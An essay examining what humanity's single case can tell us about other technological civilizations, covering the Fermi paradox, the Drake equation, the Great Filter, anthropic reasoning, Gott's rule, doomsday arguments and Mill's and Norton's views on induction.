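# What one technological civilization can tell us about all the others

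## The Great Silence and the one civilization we know

A technological species is one that can build electronics and alter its planet. Humanity is the only known example. Astronomers have searched for others since about 1960, mostly by listening for radio signals, but have confirmed no sign of technology from beyond Earth. This absence is called the Great Silence.

Scientists and philosophers have made general claims about how clever technological species are, how well they cooperate, how long they last and what kills them, even though we know of only one such species and searches of the sky have found no sign of another. Some have used those claims to forecast the human future. Judging these arguments takes a little astronomy and probability theory, and some care about what the one known case consists of.

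### Fermi's question

The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Los Alamos scientist Eric Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, traced the story in 1984 by writing to Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, the three physicists who had been at lunch with Fermi when it began. Konopinski remembered that on the way there they had talked about flying saucers and a cartoon in *The New Yorker*, which dates the lunch to the summer of 1950. At the table Fermi suddenly asked, "But where is everybody?" The others laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials.

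York also remembered Fermi estimating the probability of earthlike planets, of life on them, and of humans given life, as well as how long high technology was likely to last. Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. He then suggested that none had because interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or because technological civilization might not last long enough. York warned Jones to discount these last remarks, and Teller doubted that much had come of the conversation. The idea that technological civilizations don't last long may therefore be as old as the question, but the only evidence for this is York's uncertain memory.

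Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with first spelling out the Fermi paradox, in 1975. Planets are common, and the same physics and chemistry hold everywhere. Rocky planets in our Galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, against 4.5 billion for Earth, so if technology takes as long to appear elsewhere as it did here, the average other technological species has a 2.5-billion-year head start on us. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, estimate that a craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in a million years, which leaves time for 4,500 crossings since Earth formed.

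Michael Hart concluded in 1975 that nobody else is out there. Vidal and colleagues call that reasoning flawed, because people have barely begun to search, even within the Solar System. Their objection is strongest for quiet civilizations, since a species that lived and died a few thousand light-years away could easily have escaped notice. It is weaker for a species that spread from star to star and rebuilt whatever it found, which would be much harder to overlook.

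### The Drake equation

York's recollection resembles a formula that the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote on a blackboard on 1 November 1961, at a meeting in Green Bank, West Virginia. Drake, in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, recalled wanting to know what governs the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy; the formula became the agenda of the meeting. It reads

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

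where N is the number of civilizations in our Galaxy that are detectable now, and

- R is the rate at which stars form in the Galaxy;
- fp is the fraction of stars that have planets;
- ne is the average number of planets, per star with planets, that could support life;
- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life arises;
- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence appears;
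- fc is the fraction of planets with intelligent life that produce detectable technology;
- L is the average time for which a technological civilization stays detectable.

Astronomers have measured the first three factors reasonably well. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (Neilson, 2026) gives a star formation rate of about two solar masses a year. *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species* (Frank and Sullivan, 2015) takes fp, the fraction of stars with planets, to be about 1 and ne to be about 0.2, though Neilson puts fp closer to a fifth. With Frank and Sullivan's values, the Galaxy gains a potentially habitable planet every few years.

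The biological factors are much harder to estimate. Neilson notes that we know only that fl is greater than zero. Frank and Sullivan attribute this to having no theory to guide an estimate and only one example. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reproduce a calculation by Anders Sandberg and colleagues that includes all the uncertainty. It lets fi range from one in a thousand to 1, fc from one in a hundred to 1, and L from a hundred years to ten billion. The range for fl is so wide that some of the resulting values of N fall below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while others imply a crowded Galaxy.

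Crawford works through an optimistic case in which the first six factors multiply to one new civilization a year, so N equals L. If civilizations last 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist now, around one star in a hundred million has one, and the nearest is probably several thousand light-years away. Radio searches could easily have missed it. But some ten billion civilizations would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, and a short L is a weaker explanation for why none of them left a trace in the Solar System.

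L is also hard to interpret. A civilization stops being detectable when it dies out, but also when it changes its equipment, so a small L need not mean extinction. Neilson points out that Earth's radio leakage has already changed character since Drake's day. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) raises the possibility that another technological species could evolve on Earth after humanity's extinction, in which case Earth's L could be large even if the human share of it is small.

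Frank and Sullivan avoid L by asking whether any other technological species has ever existed. They count about 4 × 10²¹ habitable-zone planets in the observable universe. Humanity is likely to be the sole technological species so far only if the chance of one arising on each such planet is below roughly 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴. Nobody knows whether the true chance is above or below that threshold, small as it is.

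### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues from the silence that at least one step between dead matter and visible expansion must be very improbable. Hanson gives our descendants a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of starting, within a million years, an expansion at close to the speed of light that would visibly rearrange everything it reached. If others had comparable chances, somebody should have done this already. Apparently nobody has, among the billion trillion stars from which an expansion could have reached us. Hanson calls whatever makes the whole path so improbable the Great Filter.

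Hanson lists nine steps: the right star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the colonization explosion. An early filter lies before our present stage; for example, the origin of life might be nearly impossible. A late filter lies after it, and the usual candidate is self-destruction. The filter can also include both early and late steps. Hanson estimates about nine hard biological steps, then adds the need for a suitable planet and the need to avoid destroying ourselves. He observes that an average chance of one in a hundred for each of these eleven steps, or one in 10²² overall, would be enough to explain the Great Silence.

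Any late filter would have to be very strong to account for those numbers. Hanson points out that even if only one world in a million at our stage escaped nuclear war or ecological ruin, most of the filter would remain unexplained. Hanson guesses that most of it lies in the biological steps. Because the silence fixes the filter's total strength, the easier the steps behind us were, the harder the ones ahead must be. For that reason, Hanson thinks it would be bad news to discover independently evolved life on Mars or a radio signal from another star.

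This assumes that expansion is possible and that we could detect it. If even machines cannot travel between stars, much less needs explaining. Another proposal, the zoo hypothesis, is that other civilizations exist and deliberately hide from us. Crawford objects that many independent civilizations would all have to follow the same rule. He calls this an example of the monocultural fallacy, a term from Jason Wright and colleagues for taking an explanation that might fit one alien culture and applying it to every culture of every species at all times. Hanson similarly criticizes astronomers who suppose that advanced civilizations lose interest in growth. Some might, but the theory works only if practically all of them do.

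### What the single example consists of

Whitmire (2017) notes in *Implication of our technological species being first and early* that humanity is the first technological species on Earth and has been one for about 100 years. Later arguments rely on these two facts. We should add that humanity is still alive.

Each item needs a qualification. "First" means first as far as anyone can tell. Vidal and colleagues cite work by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank on how hard it would be to detect an earlier industrial civilization. Erosion and plate tectonics destroy the surface record, and artefacts or fossils from a population more than about four million years old would probably never turn up. "About 100 years" depends on what is being timed. Neilson counts about sixty years from the development of radio broadcasting and radar. He also objects to treating one technological society as the civilization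 of Earth, when Indigenous peoples have lived as civilizations in Australia for at least 60,000 years. The longer figure is the better one for estimating how long human societies can persist, but it is of little use for estimating how long a society with nuclear weapons can.

Humanity's lifetime as a technological species is unfinished, and nobody has observed a completed one. Statisticians call an unfinished observation like this censored. A medical trial would be in the same position if its only patient had enrolled last week and was still alive. It would show that a patient can survive at least a week, but not the average survival time or any cause of death. Likewise, the human case shows only that one technological lifetime lasts at least about a century. L in the Drake equation is an average over whole lifetimes, so the human case can't yet supply a value for it. Any claim about how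 technological species typically end must therefore draw on something other than observed endings.

### Reasoning from one case

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to measure what a piece of evidence is worth. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / [P(D | H) P(H) + P(D | not-H) P(not-H)]

where P(H) is the probability of H before the data and P(H | D) the probability after. In terms of odds the rule is shorter: the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are if H is true than if it is false.

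A bag holds 100 coins, 99 fair and one with two heads. You draw one and toss three heads in a row. The two-headed coin always does that and a fair coin does it one time in eight, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds that you hold the two-headed coin rise from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7 percent. Ten heads in a row would give a ratio of 1,024 and a probability of about 91 percent.

By this rule, our hundred years of survival only mildly favor the hypothesis that almost no technological species destroy themselves within a century over the hypothesis that half do. Our survival is twice as probable on the first, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Between an average lifetime of ten thousand years and one of ten million, the ratio is very nearly 1, because a species would be very likely to survive its first century on either. Even the factor of two is open to dispute, since a species that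 destroyed itself within a century would have nobody left at the end of it to do this calculation.

That worry concerns an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) introduces the idea with a fishing net. If small fish slip through the mesh, you learn nothing about them from catching a hundred fish that are all longer than six inches. Similarly, however rare intelligent life may be, every intelligent observer will come from a planet where it arose. Bostrom imagines asking every alien in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its home planet. They would all answer yes, but their answers would not show that intelligent life evolves easily.

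Selection also distorts timing. Hanson imagines having one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails. In the rare successes, the last two locks take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other. The time spent on each hard step in a successful run, such as the history of life on Earth, is therefore very weak evidence of how hard that step was.

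Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our existence is not evidence of how easily life arises, because we would find life on our own planet whether life is easy or hard to start. Baak and Snoek side with Whitmire, who replied in more recent papers that one should ask how probable the evidence was before it came about, as one does with a coin that has already landed. They calculate that if n is the expected number of detectable civilizations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, so our existence excludes only values of n below 0.051 at 95 percent confidence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a likelihood of almost the same form but uphold Carter's conclusion that our existence is barely informative. Bostrom also allows that our existence counts against theories on which intelligent life would probably have arisen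 nowhere. The common ground is that we can rule out a universe in which nobody was to be expected, but this leaves open whether the Galaxy holds one technological species or a million.

To learn more from our single case, we have to treat humanity as a typical or random member of some group, called the reference class, such as all observers or all technological species. Under the principle of mediocrity, also called the Copernican principle, we should assume we are typical of a suitable group unless we have evidence to the contrary. Some authors use this principle to argue that technological species die young. Brewer and colleagues illustrate the effect of one random draw with Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about the sizes of countries. She learns that she was born in Wales. If she began with no opinion on whether Wales or the United States has more people, she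 should now assign a probability of 3/4 to Wales having more. Her arithmetic is correct, but the United States has more people. The single draw moved her probability moderately, from 1/2 to 3/4, and any real knowledge of population figures would outweigh it.

Two competing rules make this kind of reasoning exact. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist.

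Bostrom separates them with a thought experiment. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard in a dark room. If heads, it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and you cannot see your beard. How probable is tails?

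With SSA alone, the probability of tails is 1/2, because somebody would have existed either way and so your existence is no evidence about the coin. Adding SIA lowers it to 1/3, because heads creates two observers and so counts double. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. This was certain on tails and had a chance of one half on heads, a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of tails. The probability of tails therefore rises to 2/3 with SSA alone and to 1/2 with SIA added.

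The same split appears in reasoning about civilizations. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) explains that SSA favours theories that make humanity typical within a class of similar civilizations, while SIA needs no reference class. But SIA favours a crowded universe even without observational evidence. Brewer and colleagues show that, under a related rule, someone who began undecided across many orders of magnitude would become 99.9 percent confident, just from existing, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. SSA avoids that result, but its answer seems to depend on a choice of reference class that no observation settles. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice does no harm as long as the class includes everything the question is about. For a question about all technological species, the class must include all of them, and we know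 of only our own.

### Outward and back

A common inference in the literature on this subject is that because humans are only modestly intelligent, cooperate poorly, or build dangerous machines, all other technological species share that trait. This inference needs a reason to think that the trait comes with technology itself and is not peculiar to humans. *The Case for Technosignatures* mentions the possibility that a propensity for self-destruction is "a particularly human failing", and the human example alone cannot rule that out.

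The back inference goes from the fate of technological species in general to our own. If nearly all of them perish at some stage, we should expect to perish there too, unless we know of a relevant difference. Hanson reasons this way in his warning. He starts from the observation that nobody has visibly expanded, and concludes that something stops nearly everyone and may still lie ahead of us.

An author who makes both inferences in a row risks circular reasoning. Suppose someone notes that humans are building artificial intelligence carelessly, concludes that most civilizations do the same and die of it, and then predicts from this general law that humans will probably die of it. The prediction rests only on the observation about humans, because generalizing to other civilizations added no evidence. The back inference can tell us something new about ourselves only if its premise has support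 from outside the human case, and the Great Silence is the main candidate.

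## The view that humanity is typical and typical civilizations die young

Some authors use the principle of mediocrity to draw conclusions about all technological species from a few facts about humanity: its age, the number of people born so far, and the absence of any earlier technological species on Earth. They argue that if we are typical in these respects, most technological species die young, and ours probably will too. Their argument does not rely on the Great Silence or identify a cause of extinction.

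### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published the simplest argument of this kind in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose you come across something at a moment that is not special in its history. There is then a 95 percent chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95 percent of its lifetime, and not in the first or last fortieth. If exactly one fortieth of the lifetime has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past. If thirty-nine fortieths have passed, the future will be 1/39 as long. So, with 95 percent confidence,

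age/39 < future duration < 39 × age.

A technological species that is 100 years old should therefore last between about 2.6 and 3,900 more years. The same reasoning gives it a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another 100 years, a 9 percent chance of another 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of another 10,000.

Gott (2007) reports tests of the rule's predictions in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. Of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day the 1993 paper appeared, 40 had since closed, all within the predicted limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, the rule was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one undecided. These results confirm the arithmetic that on any date chosen without regard to the things being timed, about 95 percent of those things will be in the middle 95 percent of their lives.

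They don't show that the rule gives a good forecast in an individual case. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, finds "a grain of truth" in the rule but no universal predictive power, and proposes testing it on the 24 dogs that members of his department owned. Gott expected it to succeed for at least 22 of them, with two puppies as the doubtful cases, and warns against applying the rule to the youngest dogs alone. We can recognize a puppy as young because we know how long dogs live, but nobody knows how long technological species last, so nobody can tell whether humanity is a young one.

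The rule assumes a prior opinion about lifetimes, although it seems to need none. Gott shows that it follows from Bayes' rule if the prior probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T, which statisticians call the Jeffreys prior. This prior makes a lifetime of 100 to 1,000 years as probable as one of a million to ten million. The likelihood of finding something at its present age is also proportional to 1/T, for any T longer than that age. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/T², so the probability that the lifetime exceeds N years is the present age divided by N. For an age of 100 and N = 4,000 that is 2.5 percent, which matches Gott's upper limit. Someone who began by thinking that technological species nearly always last about ten million years would still think so after learning that ours is 100 years old.

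Caves and another critic, P. Buch, objected that we are more likely to find ourselves in a long-lived species, just as people are more likely to grow up in a large town than a small one. That extra weight is proportional to the species' lifetime T, so it cancels the likelihood of 1/T and leaves only the prior. Gott replied that this is true if we know how lifetimes are distributed, but that if we don't even know their scale, the weighted prior is again 1/T and the rule still holds. Both sides' mathematics is correct, but they disagree about whether we know so little about lifetimes.

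Samuel Ruhmkorff and Tingao Jiang argue in *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials* that this sort of reasoning applies only when we have no empirical information about the quantity. Gott's example of Bill Clinton shows how much such information can help. In May 1993 Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding election dates and the two-term limit narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton went on to serve 2,795.

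The forecast also depends on the starting date. Gott used the age of *Homo sapiens*, about 200,000 years, and predicted that our species would last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. Counting from that date, humanity has a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years. Counting from the start of our technological era, technology has a 91 percent chance of ending within the same period. The two forecasts are compatible only if people are likely to outlive their technology rather than go extinct with it.

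Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, thinks that several clocks are safe to use as long as we don't choose them for being recent. He compares this to geography, where the number of people born south of you is a fair guide to the number born north of you, whether you count Scots, Europeans or everybody. But if you count only from a landmark just to your south, you will find few people in between and may wrongly conclude that few were born to your north. Simpson gives the invention of nuclear weapons as an example of a landmark in time that we should not count from. The beginning of electronics, about 100 years ago, looks like another.

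### Whitmire's two observations

Whitmire compares humanity with other species instead of comparing the present with other moments in human history. His reference class is every technological species that exists now, and he assumes there are at least a hundred or so. Much of our history may be unique, but Whitmire takes us to be typical in being the first technological species on our planet and in being early in our technological history.

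Whitmire finds it surprising that humans would be Earth's first technological species, because Earth has time for more. Climate models suggest that the land will stay habitable for animals like us for about another 1.3 billion years. If technology became possible when four-limbed animals reached land 360 million years ago, it took 360 million years to appear, and the whole window of 1,660 million years is long enough for about 4.6 periods of that length. If we start instead with the forerunners of the primates 60 million years ago, the period is 60 million years and about 23 fit. If humans died out and the other great apes survived, a successor might need only seven million years, which would allow about 187 periods.

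Let H be the hypothesis that when a technological species dies out, it typically takes its planet's biosphere with it, or sets evolution back so far that no successor has time to appear. If H is true, every technological species is the first on its planet. If H is false, Whitmire supposes, N of them arise in turn, and the chance of being the first is 1/N. From a prior probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

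P(H | first) = 1 / (1 + 1/N) = N / (N + 1).

The result is 0.82 for N = 4.6, 0.93 for N = 14 and 0.96 for N = 23. Whitmire describes a collapse of photosynthesis that depletes the oxygen in the air, but only as an example. The calculation doesn't depend on how a civilization dies.

It does depend on N, the likelihood ratio, and Whitmire's values for N are too high. He counts opportunities for a technological species to arise, but 1/N is our chance of being first only if one arises at every opportunity. If most opportunities produce no such species, being first is unsurprising even on a planet whose biosphere survives. Whitmire answers that if technology were so improbable, we should expect to arrive near the end of the window, whereas we arrived in the first 4 to 22 percent of it. He adds that Neanderthals and probably Denisovans evolved large brains in parallel with our ancestors, which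 suggests that such brains evolve easily.

Neither answer is strong. Whitmire's window starts after most of the hard steps on Hanson's list. If we count from the formation of Earth instead, we arrived nearly four-fifths of the way through the available time, about when we would expect a long series of improbable steps to finish. And since the Neanderthal line split from ours only about 500,000 years ago, both lineages inherited the results of almost all those steps from the same ancestors.

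Another possible explanation for why we are first is that the first technological species on a planet usually survives until the planet becomes uninhabitable and prevents any other from evolving. Whitmire rules this out with the second observation, that we are early, so the argument from being first depends on that observation.

Whitmire supposes that the ages of existing technological species follow a roughly normal distribution and that we are typical, so the mean is about our age, 100 years, and the standard deviation is at most about the same. Nearly all existing species are then less than a few hundred years old. Allowing for a longer tail of older species, Whitmire puts the typical lifetime at no more than about 500 years. The argument assumes most of what it is meant to establish, because it takes the mean from our own age. A uniform distribution gives a looser limit, since ages could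 run from zero to 4,000 years and a 100-year-old species would still fall just inside the middle 95 percent. This is the same calculation as Gott's upper limit, applied to a population of species instead of the life of one. If ages ran evenly from zero to a billion years, only one species in ten million would be as young as ours.

Whitmire warns that a short typical lifetime need not mean a small L in the Drake equation, since L is an average. If 99 percent of technological species last 100 years and 1 percent last a billion, L is ten million years, and the Galaxy could contain about a million technological species. But this example conflicts with Whitmire's own assumption that we are typical. At any given time, nearly all existing species would belong to the long-lived 1 percent because they last so long, and only about one in 100,000 would be as young as ours. For us to be typical, long-lived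 species must be almost absent.

### The effect of asking early

Any young species could repeat Whitmire's argument and conclude that species like it die young, whatever its true lifetime, as Whitmire himself pointed out in 2017. At the age of 100, a species that will last a billion years would reach the same conclusion as one that will last a century. If humans repeated the argument in 1,000 years, the estimate would be under 5,000 years, and if they repeated it in a million years, it would be under five million.

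Others have objected that we may be typical only of young technological species. Whitmire replied in 2018 that this merely narrows the reference class. We are typical of young technological species by definition, so we learn nothing from that. We learn something only by assuming that we are typical of technological species of every age, which Whitmire considers the best assumption without contrary evidence. One of Whitmire's five analogies is a college student who applies the principle of mediocrity to age. The student's age is typical of students, but it also falls within the middle 95 percent of all human ages. Whitmire concedes that the analogy would fail for infants.

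That concession undermines most of the reply. We know that students are in the middle 95 percent only because we know that people live for about 80 years. If people lived for 10,000 years, a 20-year-old would be in the first 1 percent. Whether a 100-year-old technological species is more like the student or the infant depends on how long technological species live, which is what Whitmire wanted to find out. Gott is more careful. He refuses to use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. A species that has only just become able to ask how long technology lasts is in much the same position.

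A better reply is that the question first comes up early, but a long-lived species could keep asking it for millions of years, so most of those who ever asked it would belong to old species. Members of old species might lose interest in the question, but Olum argues in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that this is no reason to leave them out of the reference class. Civilizations that have found the Higgs particle have also stopped wondering what its mass is, and if we ignored them for that reason, we could never infer anything about the mass from a failure to find the particle. On this view, our youth is evidence after all, if we can regard ourselves as a random draw from everyone who could ask the question.

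Even then, one draw provides only limited evidence. Suppose you start with no opinion about what share of existing technological species are young. Learning that ours is young raises the probability that young species are the majority from 1/2 to 3/4, the same shift as in the Welsh example from Brewer and colleagues. The evidence is much stronger against extreme hypotheses, such as that only one species in ten million is young, so the conclusion depends on how plausible those hypotheses were to begin with.

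### Doomsday for one civilization and for all

The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed, counts people instead of years. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (Gerig, 2012) explains it with an urn that is equally likely to hold ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a million balls, numbered 1 to a million. You draw number 7. The chance of drawing it is one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so the likelihood ratio is 100,000 and you should be 99.999 percent sure that the urn holds ten.

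Now let the numbers stand for people's birth order. Yours is about 70 billion. That is unremarkable if 100 billion people will ever live, but extraordinarily early if 10¹⁶ will. If the two totals seemed equally likely before you considered your position, the smaller one now has a probability of 99.999 percent, and it would mean that humanity dies out within a few centuries.

Whitmire rejects this argument because people who don't yet exist cannot take part in a draw. In the Second World War the Allies used serial numbers to estimate how many tanks Germany had built, but they could not have used them to estimate how many it would ever build. A more common objection, which amounts to adopting SIA, is that you were more likely to exist at all if humanity is large. With 100,000 times as many people, your chance of being one of them is 100,000 times as great, and this exactly cancels the effect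 of your early birth.

In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) start from a cosmological theory in which the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many civilizations. They ask us to reason as if we were drawn at random from the members of all of them, as SSA recommends. A long-lived civilization has far more members than a short-lived one, but both have the same number of early members, so we can't infer from being early which kind we are in. Our being early is still evidence that few civilizations are long-lived, because if many were, hardly anyone would be as early as we are. Knobe and colleagues call the conclusion that nearly all civilizations are short-lived "universal doomsday".

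On this view, we should raise our estimates only of dangers that all civilizations share. The chance that one particular asteroid is heading for Earth stays the same. But if we are unsure how many asteroids planetary systems usually contain, we should consider larger numbers more likely than before, because more asteroids would shorten the lives of civilizations everywhere.

Gerig objects that the original calculation uses the word "short-lived" in two senses, once for a civilization picked at random and once for our own. The remedy is to compare theories about the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, and Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, do this. Let f be that fraction, and let each long-lived civilization have R times as many members as a short-lived one. If a short-lived civilization has one unit of people, then the average civilization has (1 − f) + fR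 units, of which one unit is early. The probability that a randomly drawn observer is early is therefore

P(early | f) = 1 / (1 + f(R − 1)).

With R equal to one million, this likelihood is 1 if no civilization lives long, about one half if one in a million does, and about one in 10,000 if one in a hundred does. To forecast our own future, we multiply the prior for f by the likelihood and take the average value of f. If every value of f was equally probable at first, the average is 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1), or about 7 percent, down from 50 percent before we took our early position into account.

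The drop is large, but much smaller than in the older argument, and its size depends heavily on the prior. The table gives the results under four priors when R is one million. In the last two, civilizations face several independent threats, and all survival rates for each threat are equally probable.

| Prior | Chance of long-term survival before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Either all civilizations are long-lived or none are | 50% | 1 in a million |
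| Every value of f equally probable | 50% | 7% |
| Two independent threats | 25% | 1% |
| Three independent threats | 12.5% | 0.2% |

The result is even less stable when the number of threats is unknown. Gerig and colleagues compare two priors that give nearly the same initial chance of survival. The final chance is about 2 percent with the prior whose probability falls very quickly as the number of threats grows, but about four in a million with the one whose probability falls more slowly. The difference comes from the far tail of the prior. If you think there is one chance in a million that only one civilization in a billion lives long, that alone limits your chance of survival to one in a thousand. Hardly anyone's opinions about such remote possibilities are definite enough to use in a forecast.

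SIA removes the effect altogether, because it weights a universe with more long-lived civilizations by exactly 1 + f(R − 1), which cancels the likelihood. The three physicists who wrote the 2013 paper disagree about whether to accept SIA.

Simpson claims that a doomsday argument survives even with SIA. He calculates a risk of about 0.2 percent a year, or a 13 percent chance that humanity will not survive this century. In his model, SIA's preference for more observers has no effect on the size of civilizations, because a given total can come from many small ones as easily as from a few large ones. But this assumes that the total number of observers doesn't depend on how large civilizations grow. It is more natural to suppose that planets and biology determine how many civilizations begin, and that the total depends on what happens to them. If we hold the number of civilizations fixed instead,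 SIA again cancels the doomsday argument.

### Typical of what?

Whitmire's argument treats humanity as a random species, while the doomsday arguments treat each of us as a random person. These assumptions differ if civilizations vary in size, because most people belong to the large ones, just as half of humanity lives in six of the world's more than 200 countries.

*The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (Simpson, 2015) extends this to other worlds. The number of observers a civilization produces is its average population times its duration, divided by the average lifespan of an individual. A random observer will probably live in a civilization with an unusually large population, so our own is a biased sample. Simpson compares it to a loaded die whose faces come up in proportion to their values. From a single throw, you can infer that the other faces are probably lower or not much higher.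 In an illustrative model, the typical civilization has 15 million members and a planet about half the size of Earth. Since larger animals live at lower densities, Simpson also estimates that the median intelligent species weighs 314 kilograms.

Ruhmkorff and Jiang accept the direction of these inferences but not the numbers. The weight estimate relies on a relation between body mass and population density that fits humans only before large-scale farming. Applied to today's population, it would imply that a human weighs about 170 grams. They also point out that between 1 and 15 million people were alive 12,000 years ago. A civilization could therefore be as small as Simpson's typical one because it never developed large-scale farming, even if its members were not giants.

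If typical observers live in atypical civilizations, we cannot assume both that we are typical observers and that humanity is a typical species. Gott accepts this and infers that humanity probably has a larger population than the median intelligent species and will probably outlast it. Typical civilizations would then die even younger than ours. But their deaths would be a worse guide to our future, because we would have reason to expect to outlast most of them.

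Critics of mediocrity think the problem is the choice of reference class. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) points out that Earth is typical of Earth-like planets, but that this is a tautology and useless for inference. Lee Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, observes that each of us is typical of some groups and atypical of others, and calls the principle "too ambiguous to be useful". Whitmire defends the principle with the example of the first pulsar, a rapidly pulsing star that astronomers discovered in 1967. Its period of 1.3 seconds turned out to be close to the average of about 0.8 seconds for the many pulsars found later.

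The Sun is a less helpful example. In *The Habitability of Large Elliptical Galaxies* (2020), Whitmire recalls that James Gregory, Isaac Newton and Christiaan Huygens estimated the distance to Sirius by assuming that the Sun is a typical star. Sirius is about 25 times as luminous as the Sun, so that assumption places it about five times too close. Whitmire also says that the Sun is more massive than about 95 percent of stars and looks typical only among those likely to host technological life. Astronomers can correct for this because they have surveyed many stars, but nobody has surveyed technological species, so we can't tell what correction our own case needs.

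The same uncertainty affects who counts as an observer. In related work, Simpson used Earth's mixture of land and sea to argue that most habitable planets are covered in water. The argument assumes that nearly all observers live on land. *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) questions that assumption and compares several models of how land affects the chance of observers, whereas Simpson used only one.

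Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that we can meaningfully call a place typical because the universe looks much the same everywhere on a large scale, but that we can't say the same of a moment. The universe changes over time, the things we would average over eventually cease to exist, and technological civilizations may deliberately alter the future. Ćirković and Balbi cite Gott's argument as the prototype of those that ignore this problem. Whitmire avoids part of it by considering only species that exist now, but he still has to infer their eventual lifetimes from their present ages. If technological species had begun to appear only recently, all of them would be young, however long they were going to last.

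Olum works out what follows if we are typical observers. A civilization that had spread across its galaxy might occupy a billion planets with ten billion people on each. Even if only one existing civilization in ten were that large, all but one observer in a hundred million would live in such a civilization. Since we don't, either the reasoning is wrong or almost no civilization grows that large. Olum argues that treating ourselves as a random civilization instead of a random person doesn't avoid the problem. If you were in an experiment with equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000, you would still expect to be in a group of 1,000.

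Our position would be unsurprising only if no more than about one civilization in a billion could become large. Olum finds it hard to believe that any single danger could stop all the rest, and suggests that nine separate obstacles may act together, each passed by one civilization in ten. He adds that the doomsday argument would imply that nearly all civilizations are short-lived, but would not explain why.

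## The view that one case supports little without knowledge of causes

Whitmire and Gott draw their conclusions by treating humanity as a random draw from some group. Other philosophers and scientists doubt that this can teach us much unless we already know what makes members of the group alike. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill compared two cases. When a chemist reports the properties of a new substance, we believe that every other sample will have them too, and we ask for the experiment to be repeated only if we suspect a mistake. But however many black crows people had seen, we would still believe a reliable witness who said he had caught a gray one in some unexplored region. Mill asked why one instance can support a general conclusion in chemistry when countless instances are not enough for crows.

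Mill also compared two beliefs that had seemed equally safe. Europeans wrongly thought that all swans were white, and rightly thought that no people have heads growing beneath their shoulders, although the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported some. Mill noted that the testimony was, if anything, more unanimous about the swans. But it was always more credible for a bird to vary in color than for people to vary in the position of their heads.

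Mill allowed that we may sometimes generalize just because we have never met an exception, but only if we have reason to think we would have heard of one. Nobody can meet that condition for technological species, because a counterexample to almost any claim about them could exist a thousand light-years away without our knowing.

### Facts that license the step

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) answers Mill by comparing two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The first is safe because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while the second is weak because "wax" names many mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes that no universal rule separates good generalizations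 from bad ones, and that each good one depends on some fact about its subject. Even samples of an element can differ, since sulfur comes in several forms with different melting points.

*The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* (Norton 2020) gives a longer example, in which Marie Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. She and other chemists took the radium chloride crystals in these specks as representative of all radium chloride. They could do so because crystallographers had spent a century learning which properties carry over from one crystal to another. A grain of table salt may be a perfect cube, but no chemist would infer that every grain is, and salt can form octahedra when urea is present. The crystal system, which describes the axes of symmetry that cubes and octahedra share, does carry over.

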